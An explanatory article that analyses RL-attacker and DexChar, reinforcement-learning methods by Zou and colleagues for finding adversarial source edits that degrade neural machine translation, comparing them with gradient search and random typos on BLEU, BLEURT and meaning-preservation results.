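L^v = ½ · (R_t − V(s_t))².

At the first position of the example this is ½ · 0.64², or about 0.20. A single loss, which training minimises, combines both with an entropy term:

L = Σ (α · L^v − L^π − β · H), summed over the positions, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05.

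H is the entropy of the actor's two probabilities, −Σ π · log π. It is 0.69 when editing and leaving are equally probable, 0.33 when the odds are nine to one, and 0 when the actor is certain. H enters the loss with a minus sign, so the term discourages the actor from becoming certain early. Without it, an agent whose first edits went badly might stop editing and never get the experience that could correct the mistake. At β = 0.05 the term is at most 0.035 per position, so it matters mainly where editing and leaving seem about equally good.

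The training program also limits how many positions it processes before an update. If it reaches the limit before the sentence ends, it uses the critic's estimate for the current state in place of the remaining rewards. Updates are asynchronous. A working agent copies the parameters of a global agent, runs an episode and applies the resulting gradient to the global agent. Zou and colleagues keep the global agent at the end.

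### Taking turns with the discriminator

The agent could easily exploit a fixed discriminator by finding one kind of edit it overlooks and repeating it. Zou and colleagues therefore train the agent and the discriminator in turn, much as in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces imitations and another learns to spot them.

Each round begins by training the discriminator while the agent's parameters stay fixed. The program takes 50 sentence pairs from the parallel data and lets the agent edit the sources of half of them. It labels the edited pairs as mismatches and the untouched pairs as matches, and trains the discriminator on these labels. This continues until the discriminator classifies 85 per cent of a fresh batch correctly or reaches 80 steps, three times the average number that a discriminator needed against an untrained agent. The agent then trains for 120 steps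 while the discriminator's parameters stay fixed.

Training ends when the discriminator's accuracy stays at or below 52 per cent for 15 rounds in a row, where guessing would give 50. This took about 30 hours on one Nvidia 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. Zou and colleagues note that raising the 85 per cent target or lowering the 52 per cent boundary would constrain the meaning more tightly and slow training.

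Early in training the discriminator is much stronger than the agent, whose edits are still random. If each episode had a single sentence, most episodes would end after a few edits with a reward of −1. An agent that keeps receiving negative rewards tends to learn to do nothing, and then it never discovers which edits lead to positive rewards.

Batches prevent this because the agent receives the −1 only when the discriminator has rejected every sentence. Suppose it rejects each sentence with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. An episode with a single sentence would end this way four times out of five, but an episode with a batch of 50 would do so only about once in 70,000 times. Even at a probability of 0.95, more than nine batches in ten would keep at least one sentence.

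The agent uses neither the discriminator nor the reward after training. It edits new sentences without seeing a reference or a translation, so it can't check whether an edit keeps the meaning or damages the translation. Its one remaining safeguard is to make an edit only if the critic's estimate is positive.

A positive estimate from the critic is only weak evidence that editing a token is better than leaving it, because the critic estimates the value of the state, not of the edit. The agent earns a reward just for surviving, so the estimate should fall below zero only where the discriminator would probably have rejected the whole batch or the edits would probably have improved the translation.

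### Does the discriminator protect the meaning?

The discriminator has one recurrent network for the source and another for the reference. Each processes its sentence in both directions and produces a vector for every token. The discriminator averages the vectors of each sentence, joins the two averages and passes them through another layer, which outputs the probability of a match. The version Zou and colleagues described in 2025 uses Transformer layers instead of recurrent networks.

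The discriminator's training data labels every source the agent edited as a mismatch, even if the agent only replaced a word with a perfect synonym. A change of meaning can reveal an edit, since the source may no longer fit its reference, but so can an odd spelling or an unusual combination of words. The discriminator learns to use whichever clues separate the two halves of the batch, so it can reject a harmless edit that looks strange or accept a harmful one that looks normal.

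Near neighbours can include words of opposite meaning, such as "rise" and "fall", so harmful edits that look normal are not rare among them. When Zou and colleagues ran a gradient search with the same list, the search changed a sentence about a French presidential election so that 6 people were running instead of 16, and the winner would become foreign minister instead of president.

The design makes these edits hard to detect in two ways. Averaging dilutes the effect of a single changed token, especially in a long sentence. The discriminator also starts training with the translator's embeddings, in which a token and its replacement are close together by construction. It can learn to separate them, but only from the agent's edits, because it gets no examples of real changes of meaning.

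If the discriminator misses some change of meaning, the reward steers the agent towards making it. As in the frisbee example, the agent then receives up to ten times the relative degradation as reward without finding any error in the translator. Such edits may even be rewarded more reliably than edits that expose real failures, because they work best on a translator that translates faithfully.

Retraining the discriminator in every round limits this. If the agent often replaces "president" with "minister", the discriminator can learn to reject sources that contain "minister" where the reference has "president". But it learns to reject harmless edits that the agent makes often in the same way, because it penalizes predictable edits, which only partly overlap with edits that change the meaning.

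The stopping rule has a similar ambiguity. An accuracy of 52 per cent may mean that the edited sources match their references as well as the originals did, or that the agent edits very little. A sentence the agent leaves untouched is still labelled a mismatch although it is identical to the original, so a discriminator could classify it correctly only by luck. The discriminator may also be too small, or too briefly trained, to find differences that a bilingual reader would notice immediately. In any of these cases, its output carries almost no information in the last 15 rounds, while the agent continues to earn rewards for lowering BLEU.

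In 2025, Zou and colleagues tested RL-attacker on three kinds of translator in each of four translation directions, and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to check whether the edited source sentences still matched their references. People reviewed 100 of the model's answers in each experiment and agreed with at least 96 per cent of those on RL-attacker. The model classed 74 to 93 per cent of the edited sentences as matches, and the rate was lowest for English into Chinese, at 74 to 79 per cent. The other 7 to 26 per cent no longer fitted the reference, so a lower score on those sentences proves little about the translator.

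The same tests included gradient search, which draws on the same near neighbours but has no discriminator. Its edited sources matched in 76 to 99 per cent of cases. Averaged over the 12 settings, the figure was 88 per cent for gradient search and 87 per cent for RL-attacker, and the amount of editing was also similar. The comparison is slightly biased against the discriminator, because RL-attacker could also insert unknown strings where a token had no neighbours, and it was rewarded for damage that gradient search may not have achieved. Still, the results give no evidence that the discriminator preserves meaning better than the candidate list alone. Neither paper reports the direct test, which would be to train the agent without a discriminator and have people rate its edits.

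Vijayaraghavan and Roy rewarded their agent with the score of a separate network trained beforehand to judge whether two texts match. Such a network doesn't adapt as the agent learns to exploit it, but its labels do concern meaning. Lost details also matter less in classification, because a review can lose many of them and still be clearly negative, while a translation has to change with nearly every detail. In Vijayaraghavan and Roy's human evaluation, 94.6 per cent of the labels that people gave to edited reviews agreed with the original label, although the average similarity to the original was only 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3.

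### How far is this black-box?

The requirements differ a good deal between training the agent and using it:

| | To train the agent | To use it |
|---|---|---|
| Translations of edited sentences | yes | no |
| Reference translations | yes | no |
| The translator's vocabulary and tokeniser | yes | yes |
| The translator's embedding table | yes | only the finished list of candidates |
| The translator's gradients or output probabilities | no | no |

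If each of the 120 training steps in a round covers a full batch, the translator processes 6,000 edited sentences per round. Training lasts at least 15 rounds, so the total is at least 90,000 sentences, or fewer if some episodes end early. A developer can translate these on a local copy of the system, but a customer would have to send them all to the service.

The embedding table, which supplies the neighbours and the starting values for both networks, is a sizeable part of the translator's parameters. With 37,000 tokens and a standard Transformer's 512 numbers per token, it holds about 19 million numbers.

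Zou and colleagues also trained each agent on the parallel data used to train the translator. The method could use any sentences with references, but their experiments don't show how well an agent learns from other data.

NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, defines a black-box attacker as someone who may be able to query a system but has no other information about how it was trained. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the architecture. A gray-box attacker falls in between. In NIST's two common examples, the attacker has data distributed like the training data, or knows the feature representation, the form in which the system encodes its inputs. RL-attacker had the training data itself and the embedding table, so it is a gray-box attacker.

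Vijayaraghavan and Roy define black-box more strictly, counting access to the input features as white-box. They also kept the classifier's training data from their agent, using 60 per cent of each dataset for the classifier and a separate 30 per cent for the agent. But unlike RL-attacker, their agent needed the probabilities that the system assigns to its answers.

Someone without the embedding table could probably still use most of the method. The reward needs only translations and references, and the neighbours could come from a thesaurus or public embeddings. They could also train the agent against their own translator and hope that its edits work on the target system too. NIST calls this transferability and lists it among the black-box methods. Zou and colleagues tested agents on a different architecture from the one they were trained against, but did not try a thesaurus or public embeddings.

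This access is not a problem for maintaining industrial translation systems, the purpose Zou and colleagues had in mind, because a developer already has the vocabulary, embeddings and training data. The developer also has the gradients, so the practical case for doing without them depends on whether the agent finds failures faster than a gradient-based search, or finds different ones.

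## How much did the learned edits lower BLEU?

Zou and colleagues presented RL-attacker at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2020. Its edits lowered the BLEU scores of translation systems of that time by 16 to 39 per cent. A gradient search that used the same list of replacement tokens lowered BLEU about as much for the amount of source text it changed. The agent's clearer advantages are that it is faster and needs no reference translations once trained.

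The experiments covered seven translators. Three translated Chinese to English: a word-level Transformer, a subword Transformer and a subword RNN-search system. The other four were a subword Transformer and a subword RNN-search system for each of English–German and English–French. The training data ranged from 1.3 million sentence pairs for Chinese–English to 4.5 million for English–German. The Chinese test sentences came from NIST's 2002 to 2006 translation evaluations, and the English ones came from the 2013 to 2016 WMT test sets. One set in each collection also served as validation data for the translators, so the scores before the attack may be slightly too high.

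These are the results for the agent. The column chrBLEU gives the character-level BLEU between the edited and the original source, where 1 means no change:

| Translator | BLEU before | BLEU after | chrBLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, Transformer, words | 41.16 | 33.72 | 0.804 | 3.73 |
| Chinese–English, Transformer | 44.06 | 35.48 | 0.807 | 3.79 |
| Chinese–English, RNN-search | 40.90 | 31.58 | 0.785 | 3.81 |
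| English–German, RNN-search | 25.35 | 21.27 | 0.921 | 3.95 |
| English–German, Transformer | 29.05 | 19.29 | 0.875 | 3.79 |
| English–French, RNN-search | 32.60 | 22.30 | 0.843 | 3.87 |
| English–French, Transformer | 34.70 | 21.33 | 0.798 | 3.78 |

Raters scored how similar each edited source sentence was to the original on a 0–5 scale, without knowing which method had edited it. A 3 means that the key information is the same but details differ, and a 4 means that only some expressions are unnatural. The agent's average scores are all a little below 4.

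Zou and colleagues report only average scores, which don't show how much of the lost BLEU was the translator's fault. A mean of 3.8 could come from four fifths of the edited sentences getting a 4 and the rest a 3, in which case nearly all of the loss would be the translator's fault. It could also come from 70 per cent getting a 5 and 30 per cent a 1, and then much of the loss could come from sentences that now meant something else. In Zou and colleagues' 2025 check with a language model, 7 to 26 per cent of the agent's edited sentences no longer matched the reference, so the truth probably lies between these two cases.

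### Damage per unit of source change

An attacker can always lower BLEU further by editing more, so Zou and colleagues divide the damage by the amount of change. With B and B′ for the BLEU scores before and after the attack, their measure is

RD = (B − B′) / ((1 − chrBLEU) · B).

For the Chinese-to-English subword Transformer, BLEU fell from 44.06 to 35.48, a drop of 8.58 points, or 0.195 of the original score. The source changed by 1 − 0.807 = 0.193. Dividing the relative drop in BLEU by the change in the source gives an RD of 1.009.

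An RD above 1 is equivalent to meeting Michel and colleagues' success criterion, with chrBLEU as the measure of source similarity. The agent barely meets this criterion on the Chinese–English Transformer that uses subwords, and does not meet it on the one that uses words.

The RD values are about twice as high for translation from English, between 1.9 and 2.7, but this doesn't mean that the English edits were twice as effective. Chinese sentences have far fewer characters, so replacing one character disturbs a larger share of the sentence than swapping two letters does in English. RD is therefore useful only for comparing attacks on the same translator.

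### Random noise as a baseline

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) added random typos to training text to make translation models more robust. They left 60 per cent of the tokens unchanged. In each of the others, they deleted, inserted or replaced a random character, or swapped two neighbouring characters, so that "whale" became "whle", "wxhale", "whalz" or "wahle". On German text with as many real misspellings as they could insert, a model trained this way scored 23.34 BLEU, compared with 12.49 for one trained on clean text.

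Zou and colleagues also used the same noise as an attack, at a lighter and a heavier rate. Even at the lighter rate, the noise lowered BLEU more than the agent did for five of the seven translators. It also changed fewer characters each time, so its RD was roughly two to three times the agent's.

Random noise doesn't qualify as an attack because its human ratings are too low. At the lighter rate, average ratings ranged from 1.39 to 1.45 for Chinese sources and from 2.23 to 2.39 for English ones. English readers can often reconstruct a word with one wrong letter, but most Chinese words have only one or two characters, so a random change can turn them into a different word or nonsense. The agent's only advantage over random noise is therefore that it preserves more meaning, and RD is useful only for comparing attacks with similar ratings.

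### How gradient search chooses a replacement

Gradient search, the other baseline, needs a target translation Y for each source sentence. It looks for edits that make the tokens of Y less probable. Michel and colleagues express this as a quantity to be raised,

L = Σ log(1 − P(yₜ | X′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)),

summed over the tokens of Y, where X′ is the edited source. If an edit lowers the probability of a correct token from 0.9 to 0.5, that token's term rises from log 0.1 = −2.30 to log 0.5 = −0.69.

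Computing L exactly for every possible replacement would take one run of the translator per candidate. The search avoids this with a first-order estimate. It runs the translator once on the current sentence and computes the gradient of L with respect to each token's embedding. If e is the embedding of the current token and e′ that of a candidate, then

change in L ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇ₑL.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the current token were at (0.5, 0.5) and the gradient there were (2, −1). A candidate at (0.8, 0.1) differs from the token by (0.3, −0.4), so its estimate is 0.3 · 2 + (−0.4) · (−1) = 1.0. A candidate at (0.1, 0.6) differs by (−0.4, 0.1), so its estimate is −0.9. The search would choose the first candidate because its estimate is higher. To make several edits, it applies the best one, recomputes the gradient and repeats, without reconsidering earlier choices.

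The estimate assumes that L changes linearly from e to e′. It gets less reliable as the distance grows, which is one reason Michel and colleagues also tested a version restricted to near neighbours. The estimate also assumes that the rest of the tokenisation stays the same. A typo that splits one subword into three breaks this assumption, because the gradient was computed for the original token sequence. RL-attacker doesn't have this problem in training, since its reward is computed from the retokenised sentence.

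### Do gradients find better edits than chance?

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, measured how accurate the estimate is. Their translation models read words character by character, and the edits replaced, inserted, deleted or swapped characters. For a replacement, the estimate is the derivative for the new character minus the derivative for the old one. When they made the most promising replacement in every word of a German test set, the estimated and true increases in loss had a rank correlation of 0.61. The estimate can therefore put candidates in a rough order, but the top candidate will often not be the best one.

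They then compared gradient-guided edits with random ones. Each attack made one edit to every word. The table gives the BLEU scores that remained, with the gradient-guided attack before the slash and the random one after it:

| Edit | From French | From German | From Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 37.54 | 31.81 | 26.44 |
| Replace | 4.27 / 6.98 | 4.50 / 6.87 | 4.31 / 6.09 |
| Insert | 4.74 / 4.85 | 3.91 / 4.31 | 4.66 / 5.86 |
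| Delete | 4.99 / 5.86 | 5.63 / 5.73 | 6.30 / 6.62 |
| Swap | 4.87 / 5.20 | 4.94 / 4.74 | 6.05 / 5.82 |

The scores without an attack come from a slightly stronger decoding method, but the difference hardly matters when BLEU falls by 20 points or more. Random edits lowered BLEU nearly as much as guided ones, and random swaps lowered it more than guided swaps in German and Czech. Gradients helped most with replacements, where there are many characters to choose from and a random choice is usually poor.

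Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that lowering BLEU on such a brittle system is a bad test of an attack, and they set more specific goals. One was to remove a particular word from the translation. For French sources, the guided search needed 1.9 character changes per successful attack, while the random search needed 7.7. The guided search also sent the translator about a quarter as many queries, although computing gradients made the running times comparable. A harder goal was to replace one output word with another. In one case, a garbled spelling of the German "Psychotherapeut" changed "therapist" to "psychopath" in the English output.

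Guidance therefore helps when the attacker can make only a few changes or wants a specific error. RL-attacker's goal was only to lower BLEU, which random typos also do, so the comparison with gradient search depends on how much each method has to change the input to lower the score.

### The agent compared with gradient search

Zou and colleagues ran the search at a lighter setting, which edited a share of 0.2 of the tokens, and a heavier one, with 0.4, or 0.3 for the word-level translator. These are the RD values, with the human ratings in brackets:

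| Translator | Agent | Lighter search | Heavier search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, Transformer, words | 0.952 (3.73) | 0.746 (3.23) | 0.847 (2.49) |
| Chinese–English, Transformer | 1.009 (3.79) | 1.094 (3.88) | 1.004 (2.90) |
| Chinese–English, RNN-search | 1.059 (3.81) | 1.102 (3.79) | 1.053 (2.88) |
| English–German, RNN-search | 2.037 (3.95) | 1.966 (3.81) | 1.982 (3.01) |
| English–German, Transformer | 2.688 (3.79) | 2.665 (3.69) | 2.629 (3.33) |
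| English–French, RNN-search | 2.009 (3.87) | 1.818 (3.80) | 1.828 (3.25) |
| English–French, Transformer | 1.907 (3.78) | 1.982 (3.74) | 2.053 (3.68) |

The agent beats both search settings in four of the seven rows. Two of the printed values don't follow from the BLEU and chrBLEU scores beside them. The agent's 0.952 should be 0.922, and the heavier search's 1.004 should be 1.109. Neither correction changes the number of rows the agent wins.

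The differences are small except on the word-level translator and the French RNN-search system, and one of the agent's wins is by less than 1 per cent. On the Chinese–English subword Transformer, the lighter search lowered BLEU to 35.52 and the agent lowered it to 35.48. The search also changed the source less and received a slightly higher human rating. Zou and colleagues fairly describe the agent's RD as comparable to the search's.

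The paper puts more emphasis on the ratings, arguing that the agent's stay above 3.7 without any tuning, while the search loses a lot of meaning if its edit rate is too high. The search does lose a lot of meaning at the higher edit rate, but at the lower one its ratings are within 0.15 points of the agent's for every subword translator. Someone using the search would have to find a suitable rate, though 0.2 worked reasonably well for six of the seven systems.

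The agent's lead also depends on the formula used to combine damage and change. Michel and colleagues proposed adding the relative fall in BLEU to the source similarity. Under that sum, the agent would beat both settings only for the word-level translator. The heavier search does better under the sum because extra damage counts in full, even when the damage per edit stays the same. That search also preserves less meaning, so its higher sums don't make it the better attack.

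The gradient search in this test was also weaker than it might have been. Michel and colleagues used the gradient to choose both the position and the replacement. The version of Zou and colleagues samples the positions beforehand and uses the gradient only to choose among the candidates there. RL-attacker instead learns where to edit and then takes the nearest candidate. The results suggest that learning the positions helps about as much as choosing the replacements well, but they don't show how the agent would do against a search that chooses both.

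One bias favours the agent, which was trained to lower BLEU and then evaluated with it. The agent may have learned edits that lower the score more than they harm the translation. Gradient search does not use BLEU directly. Zou and colleagues changed their evaluation for this reason in 2025, measuring the damage with BLEURT, the learned metric, and dividing it by the number of edits relative to sentence length.

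### Speed and the cost of training

To compare speed, Zou and colleagues had both methods edit the same 800 Chinese sentences on one Nvidia 1080 graphics card, with memory limited to 2.5 gigabytes. The agent was much faster because it only runs its own small network over the sentence, whereas the search runs the whole translator forwards and backwards for each modified version. The memory limit probably widened the gap, since computing gradients requires storing the translator's intermediate results.

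The test doesn't include the roughly 30 hours of training on a single 1080 Ti. That is about 108,000 seconds, so if the agent saved one second per sentence, it would have to edit 108,000 sentences to make up for the training time. For a few thousand test sentences, the search could easily be quicker overall. But Zou and colleagues also edited all 1.3 million Chinese training sentences to retrain the translator, and at that scale saving a tenth of a second per sentence is enough.

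Unlike the trained agent, the search as tested needs a reference translation for every sentence it edits. It could instead use the translator's own output for the unedited sentence as the reference, and look for edits that move the translation away from that output. This would work as long as the original translation was good.

### Agents trained on another architecture

A developer who maintains several translators would save the 30 hours if one agent worked on all of them. Zou and colleagues therefore let the agent trained on each RNN-search system edit the input of the Transformer for the same language pair, and vice versa. The table gives the falls in BLEU, recomputed from the scores before and after, with the RD in brackets:

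| Translator under test | Agent trained on it | Agent trained on the other architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, RNN-search | 9.32 (1.06) | 8.76 (1.11) |
| Chinese–English, Transformer | 8.58 (1.01) | 10.92 (1.15) |
| English–German, RNN-search | 4.08 (2.04) | 8.17 (2.58) |
| English–German, Transformer | 9.76 (2.69) | 4.85 (2.11) |
| English–French, RNN-search | 10.30 (2.01) | 12.77 (1.94) |
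| English–French, Transformer | 13.37 (1.91) | 12.35 (2.27) |

The paper gets two of the French differences wrong. It reports a fall of 14.87 for the RNN-search system under the Transformer's agent, but 32.60 − 19.83 is 12.77. It also reports a fall of 10.25 for the Transformer under the other agent, but 34.70 − 22.35 is 12.35. Each reported figure is the other translator's starting score minus the score after the edits.

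The edits transfer between architectures. In three of the six rows, the other architecture's agent lowered BLEU more than the translator's own agent did. On the German RNN-search system, it lowered BLEU twice as much.

Different edit rates are an obvious explanation. In each language pair, the agent that changed more of the source did more damage to both translators. This was the RNN-search agent for translation from Chinese, with a source change of 0.215 compared with 0.193. It was the Transformer's agent for translation from English, with 0.125 compared with 0.079 for German and 0.202 compared with 0.157 for French. With only three language pairs, this pattern would come up by chance one time in eight.

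The RD values in brackets correct for the edit rate. This correction assumes that an agent changes the source by the same amount whichever translator receives it, which should be roughly true because the agent doesn't use the translator while editing. After correction, the agent from the other architecture has the higher RD in four of the six rows. In French, the order reverses for both translators, so the higher edit rate can account for the greater damage. In German, it explains only part of the difference, because the Transformer's agent changed about 1.6 times as much of the source as the other agent but did twice the damage. That agent may have learned a better policy, since two training runs of the same method can produce quite different agents. Zou and colleagues don't report repeated runs that would settle this.

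The results don't show agents specialising in the architecture they trained against. The same edits also lowered BLEU by similar proportions for the RNN-search system and the Transformer. For any given agent, the two percentage losses differ by at most four points. Michel and colleagues had found Transformers more vulnerable than LSTMs, an older recurrent design, to near-neighbour replacements, but their search chose different edits for each translator.

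Both translators for a language pair learned from the same sentences, so shared weaknesses could explain the transfer. Changes of meaning could also explain it, because a good translator of either architecture would translate the new meaning and match the old reference less closely. Human ratings of the outputs against the edited sources could distinguish between the two explanations, but Zou and colleagues collected ratings only for the sources.

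## How can the agent use spelling changes?

RL-attacker can misspell a token only if the token has no near neighbour in the vocabulary. Otherwise it has to substitute another token, so it can't produce most typos. In 2025, Zou and colleagues extended the agent with DexChar, a policy that can misspell any token. On the small translation models they tested, DexChar damaged translations more than RL-attacker did in 11 of 12 cases, and its edited sentences kept their meaning about as often as RL-attacker's.

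### What a typo does to the tokens

Zou and colleagues give the example "I love eating pineapple and kiwifruit". The tokeniser splits the names of the two fruits into four tokens, "pine", "apple", "kiwi" and "fruit". It splits the misspellings "pienapple" and "kwiifuit" into eight, of which only "apple" is unchanged: "pi", "en", "apple", "k", "wi", "i", "f" and "uit".

A search that replaces one token with another can't find this edit, because "pien" isn't in the vocabulary. Gradient search has another problem, because it computes its gradient for the original split, which the edit changes. Ebrahimi and colleagues avoided both problems by attacking translators that work on single characters, where a typo changes only a symbol or two. Michel and colleagues called the changed splits an interesting challenge and left it to others.

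Tests on subword translators misspelt up to three pieces per sentence, then joined the text and split it again. The typos did less harm than on word-level translators in all six comparisons, which covered three source languages and two architectures. A word-level Transformer translating from French lost 21.8 per cent of its chrF score, while a subword one lost 17.9 per cent. Splitting a misspelt word into pieces evidently preserves some of the information that a word-level system loses when it replaces the word with UNK.

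Typos can still roughly double the number of pieces a word is split into. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) replaced letters in English words with letters from neighbouring keys. The average number of pieces per word rose from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS, a family of small translation models, and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5.

For RL-attacker, the obstacles are the candidate list, which rarely offers a misspelling, and the discriminator, which tends to reject one.

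### How DexChar writes a misspelling

DexChar adds UNK to the candidates of every token. UNK works as a placeholder here. When the program draws it, a spelling routine produces an actual string that the vocabulary doesn't contain as a single token. The routine tries these changes in order:

1. If the program has homophones for the token, it replaces a character with one that sounds the same.
2. If that fails and the token has more than three characters, it swaps two neighbouring characters, as in "niose" for "noise". In a shorter token, it replaces a character with a neighbouring key or a look-alike, such as "ϵ" for "e".
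3. If that fails too, it repeats a character, as in "noiise", and continues until the string is missing from the vocabulary.

Within each step, the routine goes through the token from left to right and stops at the first string that qualifies.

If the program has no homophones for "evil", the routine tries swapping letters, since the word has four. Swapping the first two gives "veil", which would change the meaning, but the routine rejects it if it is in the vocabulary. Swapping the second and third letters instead gives "eivl", which is in no ordinary vocabulary, so the routine returns it. The tokeniser then splits "eivl" into pieces from its own vocabulary, perhaps "e", "iv" and "l", and the translator receives those.

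For the Chinese word 投诉 ("complaint"), the first step is enough, because replacing 投 with 头, which sounds the same, gives 头诉, which isn't a word. The article "a" may need the last step, because the neighbouring keys all produce single letters that the vocabulary probably contains. The routine would then try "aa", "aaa" and so on. In the algorithm that Zou and colleagues print, a failed repetition returns nothing, so the next attempt would have no string to lengthen. The actual program presumably keeps the longer string.

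The vocabulary check is also a crude way to preserve meaning. Readers can usually recover the original word from a misspelling that isn't a word, but a misspelling that forms another common word can mislead them. The check can still miss misspellings that form rare words, because those words may not be in the vocabulary.

The routine never deletes a character, because Zou and colleagues expect deletions to harm the meaning. DexChar therefore couldn't drop the 炸 from the Jerusalem headline, unless 爆 happened to be a near neighbour of 爆炸. The routine can double characters, and their Chinese example shows that this can be enough to cause a mistranslation. The original sentence means "This work received an unprecedented number of complaints", and the translator handles it well. Among the edits, 许多 ("many") becomes 许许多多, an ordinary expression for "a great many". The output then has a speaker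 who isn't in the Chinese: he said, "we have received a lot of complaints, the number of unprecedented."

The agent still learns only which tokens to edit. After training, RL-attacker always picks the nearest candidate. Zou and colleagues don't explain where UNK ranks by distance, so it is unclear how often DexChar misspells a token that also has neighbours.

### Teaching the discriminator to accept typos

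A misspelling reaches the discriminator as several unrelated tokens instead of a familiar one. Every misspelling in its training data also comes from the agent, so it is labeled "mismatch". The discriminator therefore learns to reject typos that any reader would understand, so the policy moves away from spelling changes before it can learn which ones work.

Zou and colleagues therefore misspell some of the untouched sources as well and keep their label "match". The rate depends on the discriminator's current accuracy ρ and on ρ̄, the accuracy at which its training stops in each round:

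ξ = ρ − ρ̄ if ρ is above ρ̄, and 0 otherwise.

The reasoning is that a discriminator should learn the basic task before it gets harder examples, and get those only once it is accurate enough. With RL-attacker's threshold of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.90, ξ is 0.05, so about one matching source in 20 would contain random typos. Even a perfect discriminator would see typos in only 15 per cent of its matching sources.

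This correction is weak. In a batch with 25 matching pairs and 25 edited ones, a rate of 0.05 produces 1.25 misspelt matches on average. If the agent misspells something in each of its 25 sentences, about 95 per cent of the sentences with typos are still mismatches. To do better than rejecting every typo, the discriminator has to find some other difference between the random misspellings and the agent's.

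The discriminator's training in each round stops once its accuracy reaches the threshold, so accuracy can exceed the threshold only by overshooting. In later rounds the agent gets better at fooling the discriminator and accuracy falls, which turns off the extra typos when the agent may be using typos most. Zou and colleagues don't report how often the rate of extra typos was above zero, or how DexChar performs without the extra data.

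### How much damage did the spelling changes do?

Zou and colleagues tested translation in both directions between English and German, with 4.5 million training pairs, and between English and Chinese, with 7.4 million. For each direction, they trained three Transformers. One had separate vocabularies and embeddings for the two languages, another shared them, and the third used fixed embeddings from mBART and learned the rest from translation data.

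The agents again learned from BLEU, but the evaluation used BLEURT. These are the losses in BLEURT points, with the average number of candidates for the 500 most frequent source tokens:

| Direction | Embeddings | Candidates | BLEURT before | Gradient search | RL-attacker | DexChar | Random typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | separate | 3.34 | 70.4 | 29.3 | 38.3 | 48.7 | 42.5 |
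| English–German | shared | 1.01 | 71.0 | 11.6 | 29.9 | 51.9 | 49.5 |
| English–German | mBART | 7.48 | 71.0 | 9.8 | 20.0 | 30.2 | 39.6 |
| German–English | separate | 4.35 | 70.9 | 7.1 | 29.2 | 42.5 | 40.7 |
| German–English | shared | 1.01 | 71.6 | 10.5 | 23.3 | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| German–English | mBART | 7.48 | 71.2 | 8.0 | 25.9 | 39.1 | 38.8 |
| Chinese–English | separate | 2.27 | 60.4 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 23.9 | 24.0 |
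| Chinese–English | shared | 1.06 | 61.1 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 15.9 | 29.0 |
| Chinese–English | mBART | 5.61 | 59.4 | 9.2 | 24.1 | 22.0 | 29.2 |
| English–Chinese | separate | 1.12 | 66.8 | 12.4 | 22.7 | 41.0 | 38.6 |
| English–Chinese | shared | 1.06 | 67.4 | 13.2 | 21.3 | 27.2 | 31.3 |
| English–Chinese | mBART | 5.61 | 66.7 | 20.5 | 22.6 | 27.4 | 28.5 |

DexChar did more damage than gradient search in every comparison, and more than RL-attacker in all but one. On Chinese–English with mBART embeddings, DexChar scored 22.0 and RL-attacker scored 24.1. Zou and colleagues report that the trained agent generates edits more than 200 times as fast as gradient search, and that the spelling routine adds very little time.

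Larger losses could come from more editing, so the paper also divides each loss by the TER between the original and the edited source. TER counts word edits per 100 words. A misspelt word counts as one edit, the same as a replaced word, however few characters changed. For English–German with shared embeddings, the loss per edit was 3.77 for DexChar, 2.27 for RL-attacker and 2.15 for gradient search. Dividing the losses by these figures gives editing rates of about 14, 13 and 5 words per 100. DexChar therefore beat RL-attacker because its edits were more harmful, whereas gradient search fell behind mostly because it made so few edits.

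Measuring damage per edit also changes the row in which DexChar beats RL-attacker. From Chinese to English with mBART, DexChar did more damage per edit (1.62 compared with 1.21) but less in total, because it edited about a third less. From English to Chinese with mBART, RL-attacker did slightly more damage per edit (1.22 compared with 1.18), but DexChar did more in total because it edited more.

### Did the sentences keep their meaning?

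BLEURT compares the new output with the old reference, so it can't distinguish a bad translation from a correct translation of a source whose meaning has changed. Zou and colleagues therefore gave GPT-3.5-turbo each edited source with its reference and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the two match in meaning. People checked 100 pairs per experiment and agreed with the model on at least 97 per cent of the DexChar pairs.

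On average, 89 per cent of DexChar's sentences matched, compared with 87 per cent for RL-attacker and 88 per cent for gradient search. DexChar's small lead over RL-attacker comes from the English–Chinese direction, and the two were nearly equal in the other three.

The matching rates limit how much of each loss can be due to changes of meaning. For English–German with shared embeddings, 9 per cent of DexChar's sentences failed the check. If each of these had lost its entire score, that would account for 0.09 · 71.0 = 6.4 of the 51.9 points lost. The other 45 or so must come from sentences that the judge accepted, so if the judge is right, most of the loss comes from translation errors.

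By the same calculation, mismatched sentences could explain most or all of the other methods' losses on Chinese sources. For RL-attacker with shared embeddings, they could explain up to 5.5 of the 5.8 points lost. For gradient search with separate embeddings, they could explain all 6.9. Those methods may still have found failures there, but the scores are no evidence that they did.

The random-typo baseline misspelled each token with a probability of 0.2, using the same kinds of character changes as DexChar. It did more damage than DexChar in half of the rows, but only 51 per cent of its sentences still matched their references. For English–German with shared embeddings, the two methods edited almost the same number of words and lowered BLEURT by similar amounts, but the judge accepted 91 per cent of DexChar's sentences and 49 per cent of the random ones.

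That difference is the paper's best evidence that the agent learned something useful, perhaps to edit words that readers can recover or do without. But the baseline also differs from DexChar in that it never replaces a token with a neighbour and may not make its changes in the same order. A fairer control would run DexChar's own routine at random positions.

### Does the number of candidates matter?

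Zou and colleagues argue that substitution is harder with fewer candidates, and that spelling changes help most in those cases. Their figures only partly support this. RL-attacker did less damage with shared embeddings than with separate ones in all four directions, which fits their argument, but gradient search doesn't follow the pattern. From German to English it did the most damage with 1.01 candidates per token, and from English to German it did the least with 7.48.

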